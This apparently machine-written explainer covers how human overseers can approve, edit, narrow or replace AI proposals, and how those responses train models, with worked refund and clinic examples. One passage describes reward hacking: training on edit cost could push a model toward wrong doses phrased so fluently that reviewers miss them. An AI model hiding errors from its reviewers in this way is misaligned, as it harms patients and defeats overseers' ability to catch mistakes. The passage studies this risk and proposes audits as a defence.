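# Letting human overseers edit, narrow or replace what an AI proposes

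## What an overseer can do with an AI's proposal

Many AI systems produce a proposal, such as a draft letter, a plan, a sales forecast or a computer command, and an overseer decides what happens to it. The overseer is usually a person but can be another AI model. In the simplest arrangement, called binary review here, the overseer can only approve or reject the proposal. Other arrangements also let the overseer change part of the proposal, limit it or replace it. These extra powers take more of the overseer's time and complicate the software, but they may be worthwhile for two main reasons, which are independent of each other. The AI system may learn more from a correction than from a yes or no, and people who can change a proposal may catch more of its errors.

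Suppose an online shop uses an AI customer-service agent that can issue refunds and send email. A customer writes that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid. The kettle cost $45 and was part of a $120 order. The agent proposes to refund the full $120 and send a stiff email of apology. A member of the shop's staff can respond in six ways.

| Response | What the overseer does | What the AI system gets back |
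|---|---|---|
| Approve | Lets the refund and the email go out as they stand | The proposal was acceptable, with no sign of whether it was excellent or barely passable |
| Reject | Blocks both | Something is wrong, with no sign of what |
| Reject with a comment | Blocks both and writes "only the kettle was faulty" | A fault described in words, which the agent must turn into a new proposal |
| Edit | Rewrites the first line of the email and keeps the rest | The old text and the new, and so the place of the fault and a better version |
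| Narrow | Cuts the refund to $45 | The old amount and the highest amount the overseer would allow |
| Counterproposal | Cancels the refund and orders a new kettle | A complete alternative, with little sign of which part of the original was at fault |

Narrowing is similar to editing, but it always leaves the agent doing less than it asked to do. An overseer can also state a limit as a standing rule, such as "never refund more than the price of the faulty item", which then applies even to cases that nobody has seen yet.

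*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and classifies feedback partly by what the person giving it intends. Approvals and rejections are meant to evaluate, corrections to instruct, and rules or constraints to describe. The paper also classifies feedback by how many options the person has. A thumbs-up button offers two, while someone free to write the desired output has practically unlimited options. Correcting a proposal takes more effort than rejecting it, because the person has to think of a better one instead of leaving that to the agent.

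Feedback can also reach the AI system either during the task or later, through training. During the task, the agent receives the feedback at once and carries on. Agent software such as LangChain's, for example, passes a reviewer's comment to the model in place of the blocked action's result. This can correct the current refund, but it doesn't change the underlying model, so the agent may well offer another customer too much next week. To make the correction last, someone has to save the overseer's responses and train the model on them.

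### How a response becomes training

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using a very large set of adjustable numbers to calculate how probable each possible next token is. Training changes those numbers. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies requests with good responses, and training makes each successive token of those responses more probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that developers usually leave the request out of the calculation, so that the model is trained only to produce the response. The developer can use the overseer's edited email for SFT as it is. An email she approved unchanged can also be used, although the model could already write that one. A rejected email with no replacement can't be used, because it doesn't include a good response to imitate.

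Other methods train models on preference pairs, each consisting of two outputs for the same request and a label marking the better one. An edit, a narrowed refund or a counterproposal immediately yields such a pair, with the overseer's version marked as better than the agent's. A rejection with a comment can also yield one if the agent tries again and the overseer accepts the second attempt. A bare approval or rejection concerns a single output, so it doesn't make a pair by itself, but a developer can still use such decisions to train a model to predict which outputs overseers will approve.

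Developers often use preference pairs to build a reward model, which is a second model that reads a request and an output and returns a score. The usual recipe takes the score of the preferred output minus the score of the other, calls the difference *d*, and turns it into a probability that a person would prefer the first:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If the two scores are equal, P is 0.5. A lead of one point makes it about 0.73, and three points about 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise −log P over all the pairs, which makes the preferences people expressed as probable as possible. The main model then generates many outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the main model towards outputs that score well. Lambert stresses that the score is only a proxy for what people want, and that optimising it too hard can make the model worse.

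Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the main model on the pairs without a separate reward model, so that the preferred output becomes more probable relative to the other.

An edit carries more information than an approval, but how much of it reaches the model depends on the training method. The overseer knew that the fault was in the first line of the email. A standard preference pair contains only two whole emails and one label, so the model has to learn where the fault was from the difference between the two texts. SFT keeps even less of what she knew, because it uses the edited email and discards the draft.

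### Earlier versions of the idea

Long before language models existed, engineers were asking how much a machine should do before a person steps in. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied people who operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Their report introduced a much-cited scale of ten levels of automation. At the first level the human does everything, and at the tenth the machine does the whole job without help. At one of the levels in between, the computer picks an action and carries it out if the human approves, which is binary review. The scale ranks arrangements by how much the machine does alone, not by what the human may do with a suggestion besides approving it.

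Twenty years later, Horvitz (1999) gave that second matter considerable attention in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. In a mixed-initiative system, person and computer can each propose, change and take over parts of a task. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that checked an incoming email for signs of a meeting, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. The user could correct the guesses before saving. If LookOut could not identify a day and time, it displayed the likely week and left the rest to the user. Under the ninth of Horvitz's twelve principles, designers should assume that users will often want to complete or refine what the system has done. On this view, even a wrong guess had some value because it put the user near the right page of the calendar.

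Horvitz also gave a rule for when such a system should act at all. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the service, given the evidence in the email. Acting brings a benefit *b* over doing nothing if the user does want it, and a cost *c* if the user does not. The expected benefit of acting is then *pb* and the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*c*, so the system should act when

p > c / (c + b)

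The system can also ask first. A question usually bothers the user less than an unwanted action, but it is less useful than taking a wanted action right away. With asking as a third option, the system has two probability thresholds instead of one. Suppose the right choice between acting and doing nothing is worth 1, the wrong choice is worth 0, and a question is worth 0.8 either way. The system should then do nothing if the probability that the user wants the action is below 0.2, act if it is above 0.8, and ask in between.

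Under the rule, anything that makes a mistaken action less harmful lowers the threshold for acting. In Horvitz's example, a larger screen lowers it because an unwanted window covers less of the user's work. Making mistakes easy to correct should have the same effect, so the system would guess more often and the overseer would have more guesses to check.

As Horvitz describes it, LookOut learned from whether users opened the calendar after an email and how long they waited before doing so. He does not describe it learning from the changes users made to a proposed appointment, even though it invited these corrections.

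A more recent scale, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), defines five levels by the role the user plays. A "collaborator" can edit the agent's plan directly and take over the work at any time. A "consultant" can ask for changes, but the agent makes them. An "approver" mostly confirms or refuses particular steps. Feng and colleagues treat the choice among these roles as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is, so the same refund agent could run under any of them. They worry that approvers will start rubber-stamping, and they leave open how to keep approvers engaged. Editing might help, since a user has to read at least some of an email to rewrite it.

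### Teaching the model and catching its errors

An overseer's response to a proposal can work well as teaching and badly as a check, or the other way round. Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to draft replies to patients, and one draft gives twice the prescribed dose of a medicine. The reviewer finds the opening curt, rewrites it warmly, and sends the message without noticing the dose. Her review failed as a check on the dose, but her edit is still a useful lesson in tone, which training on preferences picks up well. Lambert describes that stage of training as largely a matter of style, while rejecting the view that it is only superficial.

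The effect of the wrong dose depends on the training method. SFT on the edited message trains the model to reproduce all of it, including the wrong dose. A preference pair is less harmful here, because a reward model learns from the difference between two scores and both versions contain the same wrong dose. If the score were simply a sum of points for tone and points for dosage, the dosage points would cancel. Real reward models don't separate the two so cleanly, but the pair at least contains no evidence for or against the wrong dose. The record of the reviewer's edits doesn't show whether she checked and endorsed a passage she left alone or never looked at it.

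A bare rejection, by contrast, can work well as oversight but give a developer little help in improving the agent. If the overseer at the online shop sees that $120 is too much and presses "reject", the shop keeps its money. But the agent gets no indication of whether the problem was the amount, the email, or some doubt about the customer's story.

Anchoring, the pull of a starting value on a person's final judgment, complicates both questions. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman observed in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) that people who have a relevant value to hand often estimate a number by adjusting from it. They counted this among the mental shortcuts that usually work well but lead to systematic and predictable errors. An AI's proposal is such a value. An overseer who would have entered a refund of $45 in an empty box may see a proposed $120, feel that it is high, and lower it to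 $90. Her edit moves the refund in the right direction, but the shop still pays twice what it should.

Binary review doesn't prevent anchoring, since the overseer sees the $120 there too. Editing also records the half-corrected figure, which may be a poor training target even if it improves on the proposal. A preference pair that ranks $90 above $120 is accurate, but SFT would treat $90 as the correct answer.

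It is hard to know without experiments whether the power to edit makes people better at finding errors. Rewriting should help because it forces some engagement with the text. But it is also satisfying and can distract from checking, so a reviewer fixing a clumsy sentence may miss a wrong number in the next one. To test this, researchers need to give reviewers proposals with known errors and count how many survive review. The question about teaching needs a different experiment, which trains models on different sorts of feedback and compares how they perform on new requests.

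## What theory says an edit can teach a learner

Under stated assumptions, theorists can calculate how much an edit narrows down what the overseer wants, which gives a first estimate of how much it can teach a learner. Edits have a large advantage if she knows exactly what she wants and looks at everything. That advantage shrinks, and can even reverse, if she is hurried, careless or swayed by the draft.

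### Feedback as a choice among options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single description for many kinds of feedback that people give to robots. The person has a reward function *r*, which gives each possible behaviour a number for how good she thinks it is. The learner can't observe this function. It observes only that she picked an option *c* from some set of options, and it assumes that she did so with probability

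P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The number β stands for how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she picks at random, and at a very large β she always picks the best. With only two options, this is the same formula that reward models use, with *d* equal to β times the difference in reward.

Some responses are not behaviours, so the learner also needs a rule that translates each option into something the robot could do. Jeon and colleagues call this rule the grounding.

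| Feedback | Options the person chose from | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on display | Itself |
| Correction | Every push she could have given the robot's arm | The original movement, bent smoothly to pass through the new point |
| Switching off | Pressing the switch or leaving it alone | Stopping where it is, or carrying on as planned |
| Reward or punishment | Praise or reproach | What the robot did, or what she had expected it to do |

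Reward and punishment come closest to binary review. People tend to judge a robot against their expectations, so a reproach means that the person had something better in mind, but the learner has to guess what it was.

After each response, the learner updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. It calculates how probable the person's choice would be under each reward function she might have, and shifts belief towards the functions that make the choice probable. A choice from a larger set of options can therefore carry more information. Pressing the off switch is evidence only that stopping was better than carrying on, while picking one push out of hundreds is evidence that it was better than each of the others.

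An overseer who can respond in several ways also reveals something by her choice among them, which Jeon and colleagues call the meta-choice. If the shop's staff can only approve or reject, a rejection may mean that the refund was $5 too high or that the customer is a fraud. If they can also change the amount, a rejection suggests a problem that changing the amount would not fix. So the power to edit can make a rejection more informative. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a grid with patches of lava, and a human who could either correct its route or switch it off. A learner that considered the option she had not chosen inferred her reward function more accurately than one that ignored it. But when the simulated human chose the kind of feedback at random, treating that choice as informative made the learner worse.

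### How many bits an edit carries

The refund example allows an exact calculation. Suppose the overseer's ideal refund for a new complaint is one of eight amounts: $15, $30, $45 and so on up to $120. The agent doesn't know which, so it treats all eight as equally likely and proposes the fourth, $60.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Finding one amount among eight takes three such questions, since each halves the field, so the agent lacks 3 bits. If the overseer's response depends only on her ideal amount, the information it carries on average is

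H = Σ p · log₂(1/p)

where the sum runs over her possible responses and *p* is the probability of each. Jeon and colleagues give a more general formula, which also allows for errors in her choice and reduces to this one when she makes none.

| What the overseer does | Her possible responses | Arithmetic | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves only the exact ideal, rejects the rest | Approve 1/8, reject 7/8 | 1/8 × 3 + 7/8 × 0.193 | 0.54 |
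| Says "less", "more" or "as is" | Less 3/8, more 4/8, as is 1/8 | 3/8 × 1.415 + 4/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 3 | 1.41 |
| Edits to the exact ideal | Eight amounts at 1/8 each | 8 × 1/8 × 3 | 3 |
| Approves anything within one step of the ideal, rejects the rest | Approve 3/8, reject 5/8 | 3/8 × 1.415 + 5/8 × 0.678 | 0.95 |
| Leaves alone anything within one step, edits the rest exactly | Leave 3/8, five amounts at 1/8 each | 3/8 × 1.415 + 5 × 1/8 × 3 | 2.41 |

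An exact edit carries more than five times as much information as an exact approval or rejection. If the overseer tolerates small errors, the ratio falls to about two and a half. Editing becomes less informative because $45, $60 and $75 now all lead to the same response. Binary review becomes more informative because the probability of approval rises from 1/8 to 3/8, which is closer to the 1/2 at which a yes-or-no answer carries the most information.

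An overseer who says only "less" or "more" conveys nearly half the information of an exact edit, without having to work out the right figure.

The advantage of editing also depends on how good the agent already is. An edit gives the agent all the information in a rejection, plus a replacement. In the exact case, the replacement is one of seven equally likely amounts, so it carries 2.81 bits, but the agent receives one only 7/8 of the time. Adding the 0.54 bits from binary review gives 0.54 + 7/8 × 2.81 = 3 bits per proposal. Now suppose a better agent proposes the ideal amount nine times in ten, and its errors fall evenly on the other seven amounts. Binary review then carries 0.47 bits per proposal and editing 0.75. The advantage shrinks because the agent receives a replacement, which still carries 2.81 bits, only one time in ten.

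Another way to compare the two is to count mistakes. Suppose the ideal refund never changes and the agent remembers every response. An overseer who edits will see at most one wrong proposal. If she only approves or rejects, the agent has to try the amounts in turn and will be wrong 3.5 times on average before it finds the right one. The average for editing is 7/8, because the first guess is right one time in eight. Binary review therefore leads to four times as many mistakes, and with 100 possible amounts it would lead to fifty times as many.

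Something similar holds when the right answer varies from case to case and the learner has to discover the rule behind it. Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, compared a learner that sees the correct answer after every prediction with one told only whether it was right. If one of the candidate rules fits every case, the second learner's error rate is at most 8 · |Y| · log|Y| times the first's, where |Y| is the number of possible answers. They showed that this bound can't be improved by more than a logarithmic factor, so in the worst case the second learner's disadvantage grows roughly in proportion to the number of answers. If no rule fits perfectly, the disadvantage grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of |Y|, and *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification* (2024) established that this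 growth is unavoidable for large collections of rules.

These results apply only loosely to an email, which has many acceptable versions. They also allow for cases where knowing that one answer is wrong doesn't help the learner judge the others, whereas an overseer who rejects $60 as too generous would also reject $75.

### When a wider choice teaches less

The calculation so far assumes that the overseer never makes mistakes. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested what happens when she does. They compared two types of feedback in simulated grid worlds. In a demonstration, a person shows the robot a whole route and so chooses among all possible routes. In a comparison, the person chooses between two routes. The simulated person had the same β for both types, with a lower β meaning more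 mistakes. At high β, demonstrations carried more information, as the size of the choice set would suggest. At low β, comparisons carried more. Their explanation is that most options in a large set reveal little about what the person wants, and a careless person often picks one of these, while a well-chosen comparison leaves them out.

The refund example shows the same reversal. The reward falls by one point for every $15 step away from the ideal. The agent can either let the overseer enter any of the eight amounts or ask her which would be better, $15 or $120. At β = 0.69, each step away from the ideal halves the chance that she enters an amount. The agent then learns 0.68 bits from free entry and 0.58 from the question. At β = 0.22, each step cuts the chance by only a fifth. Both figures fall, but the agent now learns more from the question (0.15 bits) than from free entry (0.10). A distracted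 overseer may therefore teach an agent more by answering a crude question than by entering an amount.

How much an agent learns from an edit also depends on how it interprets the edit. Suppose the overseer changes $60 to $45. If the agent assumes that she entered her exact ideal, it has found the answer and gained all 3 bits. If it assumes only that she prefers $45 to $60, it can rule out every amount above the midpoint of $52.50. That leaves $15, $30 and $45 as possibilities, a gain of 1.4 bits. The preference pairs from the previous section use this more cautious interpretation.

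Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measured how much the cautious reading limits what a learner can infer from a correction. They counted a correction as a single comparison between the robot's route and the corrected one, and calculated what share of all possible reward functions remained consistent with the feedback. For every budget they tried, from one response to twenty, demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. Demonstrations did so well because the learner took each one to be better than every alternative from the same starting point.

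Corrections were less informative than ordinary comparisons because a correction only compares routes from the same start. An ordinary comparison can use any two routes, and Larian and colleagues proved that this makes comparisons the most informative of the four when feedback is unlimited. An edited email has the same limitation as a correction. It shows how the overseer would have answered this customer, but not whether the reply to this customer was better than the reply to the previous one.

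### Learning from something slightly better

A learner that reads edits cautiously learns less from each one, but it can still come as close as one likes to the best output, provided the improvements are large enough and keep coming. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) proved this in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*.

In each round *t* of coactive learning, the system receives a request x_t and offers an output y_t. The user returns a version ȳ_t that only has to be somewhat better, and she may do so without knowing it. For example, someone who sees search results A, B, C, D and clicks on B and D has in effect shown that she would have preferred the order B, D, A, C, although an even better order probably exists.

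To say how good an output is, Shivaswamy and Joachims describe it by a list of numbers φ(x, y), called features. An email might have one feature for warmth and another for length. The user has a list of weights w\*, unknown to the system, for how much she cares about each. Her utility U(x, y) is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. If y\*_t is the best possible output for the request, her feedback is α-informative when

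U(x_t, ȳ_t) − U(x_t, y_t) ≥ α · [U(x_t, y\*_t) − U(x_t, y_t)] − ξ_t

The left side is the improvement she made, and the square brackets contain the improvement that was possible. The number α, above 0 and at most 1, is the share of the possible improvement that she can be relied on to make. The slack ξ_t is how far she falls short of that share in round t. The overseer who cut a $120 refund to $90 when $45 was right made $30 of a possible $75 improvement. If each excess dollar is equally bad, her α is 0.4 with no slack.

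The learning rule, called the preference perceptron, is very simple. The system starts with all its weights at zero and always offers the output that scores highest on its current weights w_t. After the user responds, it adds the features of her version and subtracts those of its own:

w_{t+1} = w_t + φ(x_t, ȳ_t) − φ(x_t, y_t)

Suppose the system drafts an email with warmth 1 and length 5, and the user's version has warmth 3 and length 4. The weight on warmth rises by 2 and the weight on length falls by 1, so future drafts will tend to be warmer and shorter. If she changes nothing, the two versions have the same features and the weights don't change.

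Shivaswamy and Joachims measure success by average regret, which is how far the system's outputs fall short of the best possible ones, averaged over all *T* rounds. They proved that

average regret ≤ (1/αT) · Σξ_t + 2R‖w\*‖ / (α√T)

Here Σξ_t is the total slack over all rounds, *R* is the greatest length of any list of features, and ‖w\*‖ is the length of the user's list of weights. Length means the square root of the sum of the squares. The part with ξ is the slack term, and the other part is the learning term.

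In the proof, each update increases the overlap (dot product) between the system's list of weights and the user's true list by exactly the utility her edit added. But the system's list grows slowly. Each update adds a list of length at most 2R, which never points along the current weights because the system had already offered the output those weights ranked highest. After *T* rounds, the system's list therefore has length at most 2R√T. Two lists can't overlap by more than the product of their lengths, so the total improvement from all the user's edits is at most 2R√T · ‖w\*‖. Since she delivers at least a share α of the possible improvement, apart from the slack, the total shortfall is also limited. Dividing that limit by *T* gives the bound.

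With R = 1, ‖w\*‖ = 1, α = 0.5 and no slack, the learning term after 100 rounds is 2 / (0.5 × 10) = 0.4, on a scale where two outputs can differ by at most 2. After 400 rounds it falls to 0.2. If α is 0.25 instead, the term is 0.8 after 100 rounds and takes 400 rounds to fall to 0.4. So a user whose edits go half as far has to make four times as many of them for the same guarantee.

An average slack of 0.05 per round adds 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 to the bound, and more rounds don't reduce this if the user keeps making the same mistakes. Halving α also doubles the slack term if the slack stays the same, but in practice the slack may fall because a lower α sets a lower standard for the user's edits. The system doesn't need to know α, and the bound holds for every value of α, so an analyst can choose the value that gives the tightest bound.

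The system can also save up edits and update its weights only once every *k* rounds, but this multiplies the learning term by √k. Retraining after every hundred edits, for example, makes the learning term ten times as large as updating after each one. Shivaswamy and Joachims also proved that no algorithm can beat the 1/√T rate in general.

Their experiments suggest that weak feedback does less harm than the bound allows. On web-search rankings, they simulated users who delivered all the possible improvement (α = 1) and users who delivered at least a tenth of it. Regret was higher with the weaker feedback, but by much less than a factor of ten, because users who had to deliver at least a tenth often delivered much more. When they replaced these perfectly consistent users with feedback based on real relevance ratings, which no set of weights could fit exactly, regret levelled off above zero,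 as expected from the slack term.

Shivaswamy and Joachims also checked whether real behaviour provides usable improvements, using records of 16 students searching the web. Moving the clicked results to the top made the ranking better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. In most of the remaining cases, the clicks didn't change the ranking. They note that a system can easily detect and discard these cases.

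Later work changed the measure of success or added to the feedback. *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) assumes that an expert makes a series of small improvements and stops when the next one would gain less than some amount κ. It bounds the expert's effort instead of the regret. For a version of the perceptron that makes larger updates after longer series of edits, the expert makes at most 4R²‖w\*‖²/κ² edits in total, however many problems she handles. The bound doesn't guarantee that the outputs are as good as they could be, since she doesn't make improvements that would gain less than κ.

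*Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2017) deals with the case where the system has no feature for what the user cares about. If the refund agent has no feature for the price of the faulty item, no number of reduced refunds will teach it the rule. When no set of weights could explain all the edits so far, the paper's system asks the user why her version is better and turns the answer into a new feature. The regret bound has the same form as before, with an extra amount in the slack term for features that are still missing. The paper gives a formal reason to collect a comment along with an edit.

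### Unread text, anchored figures and uneven reliability

All this theory treats the overseer's response as a judgment on the proposal, an assumption that is most doubtful when she says nothing about a passage. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied learners that are wrong about which options a person considered. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping made it the only one she noticed. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that she likes flashy wrapping and high prices.

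The clinic reviewer who rewrote a curt opening and missed the doubled dose was in the same position as the shopper. She considered only how to word the opening. A learner that assumes she considered every possible version of the message will infer that she preferred the doubled dose to the correct one.

In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, mistakes of this kind often made no difference to the robot's behaviour, and the median loss was zero. The damage came mainly when the person never considered the best option and the options she did consider only partly overlapped with those the robot assumed. The loss then could be ten times the worst loss from milder mismatches. In the extreme case, the person's choice was the worst of the options the robot had assumed, and the robot learned the opposite of what she wanted.

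Anchored edits are easier to cope with, at least in principle. Suppose an overseer's ideal is $45 and she always closes 40% of the gap. She will cut a proposed $120 to $90. If the agent proposes $90 next time, she will cut it to $72, then to $61, then to $55, and so on. Coactive learning is designed for this kind of partial improvement. But the proposals keep improving only if she keeps editing. If she leaves alone anything within $15 of her ideal, she will accept $55, and the agent will go on paying about $10 too much.

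SFT has no such tolerance. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) derive guarantees for language models trained on edits. They warn that SFT can fall short when users only partly improve a draft, and suggest preference training for such cases.

The remaining assumption concerns β. Pressing a button is easier than composing a paragraph, so the same person may be reliable at one and erratic at the other. Ghosal and colleagues found that assuming too high a β does more harm than assuming too low a one, because the learner becomes confident in the person's mistakes. In the anchored refund example, suppose the agent is unsure whether the ideal amount is $45 or $90, and the overseer, whose ideal is $45, enters $90. Because $90 is three steps from her ideal, her response favours $90 by a factor of exp(3β). This factor is about 4.5 at β = 0.5,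 which a few better responses can outweigh, but about 400 at β = 2.

Researchers can estimate β instead of guessing it. Ghosal and colleagues told people what to aim for, collected their feedback, and calculated which β best explained how often that feedback matched the goal. In a study with seven people, the researchers deliberately made demonstrations awkward by having the controls slip. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. A system that learns from both edits and approvals would therefore need to measure the reliability of each separately.

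### How missed errors become training labels

Misra and colleagues state the usual goal for a system that learns from edits, which is to minimize the total edit cost of its drafts. A draft's edit cost rises with the amount of text the user changes and is zero if she changes nothing, which they call an empty edit. They argue that users' edits should be of reasonable quality because users have a stake in solving their own problems. That is plausible for someone fixing the tone of her own email, but less so for a reviewer with two hundred messages to other people's patients in her queue.

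Suppose such a reviewer receives 100 drafts and 10 of them give a wrong dose. She notices and fixes 4 of the errors and changes nothing else. The other 96 drafts go out unedited. Their edit cost is zero, so all 96 count as perfect in the training data, including the 6 that give a wrong dose.

SFT on the final texts then trains the model to write 6 wrong doses in every 100 messages. A model trained to predict edit cost will predict less than half the correct value for a wrong dose, because only 4 in 10 wrong doses led to an edit. The preference perceptron doesn't learn from an unchanged draft, so the missed errors don't teach it anything wrong, but they do weaken its guarantee. If each wrong dose lowers utility by one unit, the 6 that slip through add exactly 0.06 to the slack term, whatever the value of α, and more rounds won't remove it if she keeps missing errors at the same rate.

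Optimisation can make this worse. A model can reduce the number of edits by making fewer errors, or by making errors that the reviewer is less likely to notice. Suppose the model changes so that its wrong doses appear in fluent, confident sentences, and the reviewer catches 1 in 10 of them instead of 4 in 10. If it still makes 10 errors per 100 drafts, the number of edits falls from 4 to 1. Even if it makes 20 errors, she edits only 2 drafts, so the edit cost halves while the number of wrong doses that reach patients triples, from 6 to 18. This can happen without any intent, because training favours whatever lowers the edit cost. The theory doesn't capture the problem either, because Misra and colleagues define the ideal model by its expected edit cost, so an error that no user ever notices doesn't count as an error.

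The most direct remedy is an audit, in which someone carefully checks a random sample of the untouched drafts. A small audit can easily mislead. If the auditor checks 20 of the 96 drafts, there is about one chance in four that she finds none of the 6 errors. But each error she does find is especially useful for training, because ordinary review lets that kind through. Seeded errors, which someone plants in the drafts on purpose, give a quicker estimate of how many errors the reviewer catches. As with Ghosal and colleagues' calibration tasks, the right answer is known in advance. The planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones, or the estimate will be wrong.

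With an estimate of the catch rate, a developer can give untouched drafts less weight instead of treating them all as perfect. If a share *e* of all drafts are wrong and the reviewer catches a share *c* of the wrong ones, the probability that an untouched draft is correct is

(1 − e) / (1 − e · c)

In the example this is 0.9 / 0.96, or about 94%. Evidence of how much attention the reviewer paid can refine the figure for each draft. If she opened the patient's record and spent a minute on the message, and reviewers who do so catch 80% of errors, the probability rises to 98%. If she approved it within a second of it appearing, *c* is close to zero and the probability stays at 90%. Her approval then adds no information, and the developer can leave the draft out of the training data. Time on screen is an imperfect guide, since a reviewer may have the message open while she answers the phone.

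Another remedy would be for the clinic's software to show the proposed dose next to the prescribed one and ask the reviewer to confirm or change it. Jeon and colleagues point out that options nobody displays are risky to learn from, because the learner may be wrong about what they were. Here, the reviewer would be choosing between two figures in front of her. This works only for the kinds of error the designers thought of, and a reviewer can still click "confirm" without reading, so the clinic would still need audits.

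## Training experiments with simulated editors

Testing these predictions requires thousands of edits from an overseer whose preferences the researchers know exactly. People are slow and often can't say what they want, so several research groups have used a second language model as the editor. They give the editor a written preference, hide it from the model under test, and measure how much editing that model's drafts still need as it learns.

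### Turning edits into written preferences

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced test tasks that later studies have reused. In its framework, PRELUDE, a writing assistant either summarises a document or turns notes into an email. The documents come from five sources for summaries and four for emails, each with its own hidden preference. Summaries of Wikipedia pages, for example, should be brief bullet points, while summaries of film reviews should be in question-and-answer form. The assistant sees the document but not the name of its source. GPT-4 simulates the user by first checking whether the draft satisfies the preference, then rewriting it only if it doesn't. When Gao and colleagues left out the check, GPT-4 rewrote every draft, including the good ones.

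The assistant is also GPT-4, and its internal numbers never change. Gao and colleagues decided against retraining it because a separate model for every user would be expensive and could lose the safety guarantees that testing had given the original. Their algorithm, CIPHER, learns by keeping notes instead. For each new document, it takes four steps:

1. It finds the most similar earlier documents (one or five, depending on the version).
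2. It looks up the preferences it noted for those documents and, if there are several, has GPT-4 merge them into one.
3. It adds that preference to the prompt and produces a draft.
4. It compares the draft with the user's version. After a substantial edit, GPT-4 writes down a preference that would explain the change, and CIPHER stores it with the document. After a trivial edit or none, CIPHER stores the preference it has just used.

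The last step treats an unedited draft as approval of the preference it was based on. This is safe here because the simulated user has actually checked the draft.

Gao and colleagues added up the edit cost over 200 documents, counting the tokens that the user inserted, deleted or replaced.

| Assistant | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Learns nothing | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| Keeps one preference for all documents, revised every round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
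| Sees five similar past edits in the prompt (best version) | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CIPHER (best version) | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Knows the hidden preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by just under a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. Even the assistant that knew the preference needed some editing, so it is fairer to measure CIPHER by how much of the possible reduction it achieved, which was 37% for summaries and 78% for emails. When the assistant kept a single preference for all documents, its summaries needed more editing than if it had learned nothing, probably because following the wrong preference creates more work than following none.

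The share of drafts that the user left unedited rose only slightly over the 200 rounds. Much of the gain therefore came from drafts that still needed editing, but less than before. A log of approvals and rejections would have shown little of this progress.

Gao and colleagues also asked three people to edit a mixed batch of 20 summaries, some from CIPHER and some from the assistant that knew the preference. On average, each person's edits came to 211 tokens for CIPHER's summaries and 98 for the others. They could see the hidden preference, and CIPHER had already finished learning, so the check doesn't show whether CIPHER can learn from human edits.

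Edit cost is a rough measure. In an example from *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025), GPT-4o summarised an article about hot dogs three times, twice as a haiku and once as a short sentence. One haiku was closer in edit distance to the sentence than to the other haiku. Two texts can satisfy a preference equally well and share few words, so a draft's edit cost depends partly on which acceptable version the editor happens to write.

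### Three kinds of feedback from one edit

CIPHER does not change the model itself. Misra and colleagues, two of whom had worked on PRELUDE, studied training the model on a log of past edits. Each edit provides a target text for SFT, a preference pair for DPO, and a cost. The developer can train a second model to predict a draft's cost and use it like a reward model, with lower costs counting as higher scores. These predictions may be badly wrong for drafts unlike those in the log, so the theoretical version of this method uses the highest cost predicted by any model that fits the log reasonably well.

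To compare the three methods, Misra and colleagues had to assume something about how people edit. Their main assumption is the balance equation:

q(A → B) / q(B → A) = π\*(B) / π\*(A)

Here q(A → B) is the probability that the user turns draft A into text B, and π\*(A) is the probability that the ideal model writes A. The ideal model minimizes expected edit cost plus a penalty for differing from the starting model.

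Suppose the ideal model would write a warm email 60% of the time and a formal one 20% of the time. The user must then be three times as likely to make a formal email warm as to make a warm one formal, for example 30% against 10%. Out of 100 emails from the ideal model, she would make 6 of the 20 formal ones warm and 6 of the 60 warm ones formal, so the mix would stay the same. Users can therefore be inconsistent, as long as the probabilities of the two edits are in the right ratio.

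The second assumption is that the user has at least some probability γ of turning any draft into the best possible output. An error that reviewers never correct violates this assumption, because a draft containing it can't become the best possible output.

Together, the two assumptions imply that edited texts are closer to the ideal than the drafts were (the contraction lemma). Distance is the share of outputs that would have to change to turn one mix of outputs into the other. If drafts start at a distance of 50% and γ is 0.3, the edited texts are at most 0.7 × 50% = 35% away. This is because editing leaves the ideal mix unchanged, and at least 30% of the time the user writes the best output regardless of the draft.

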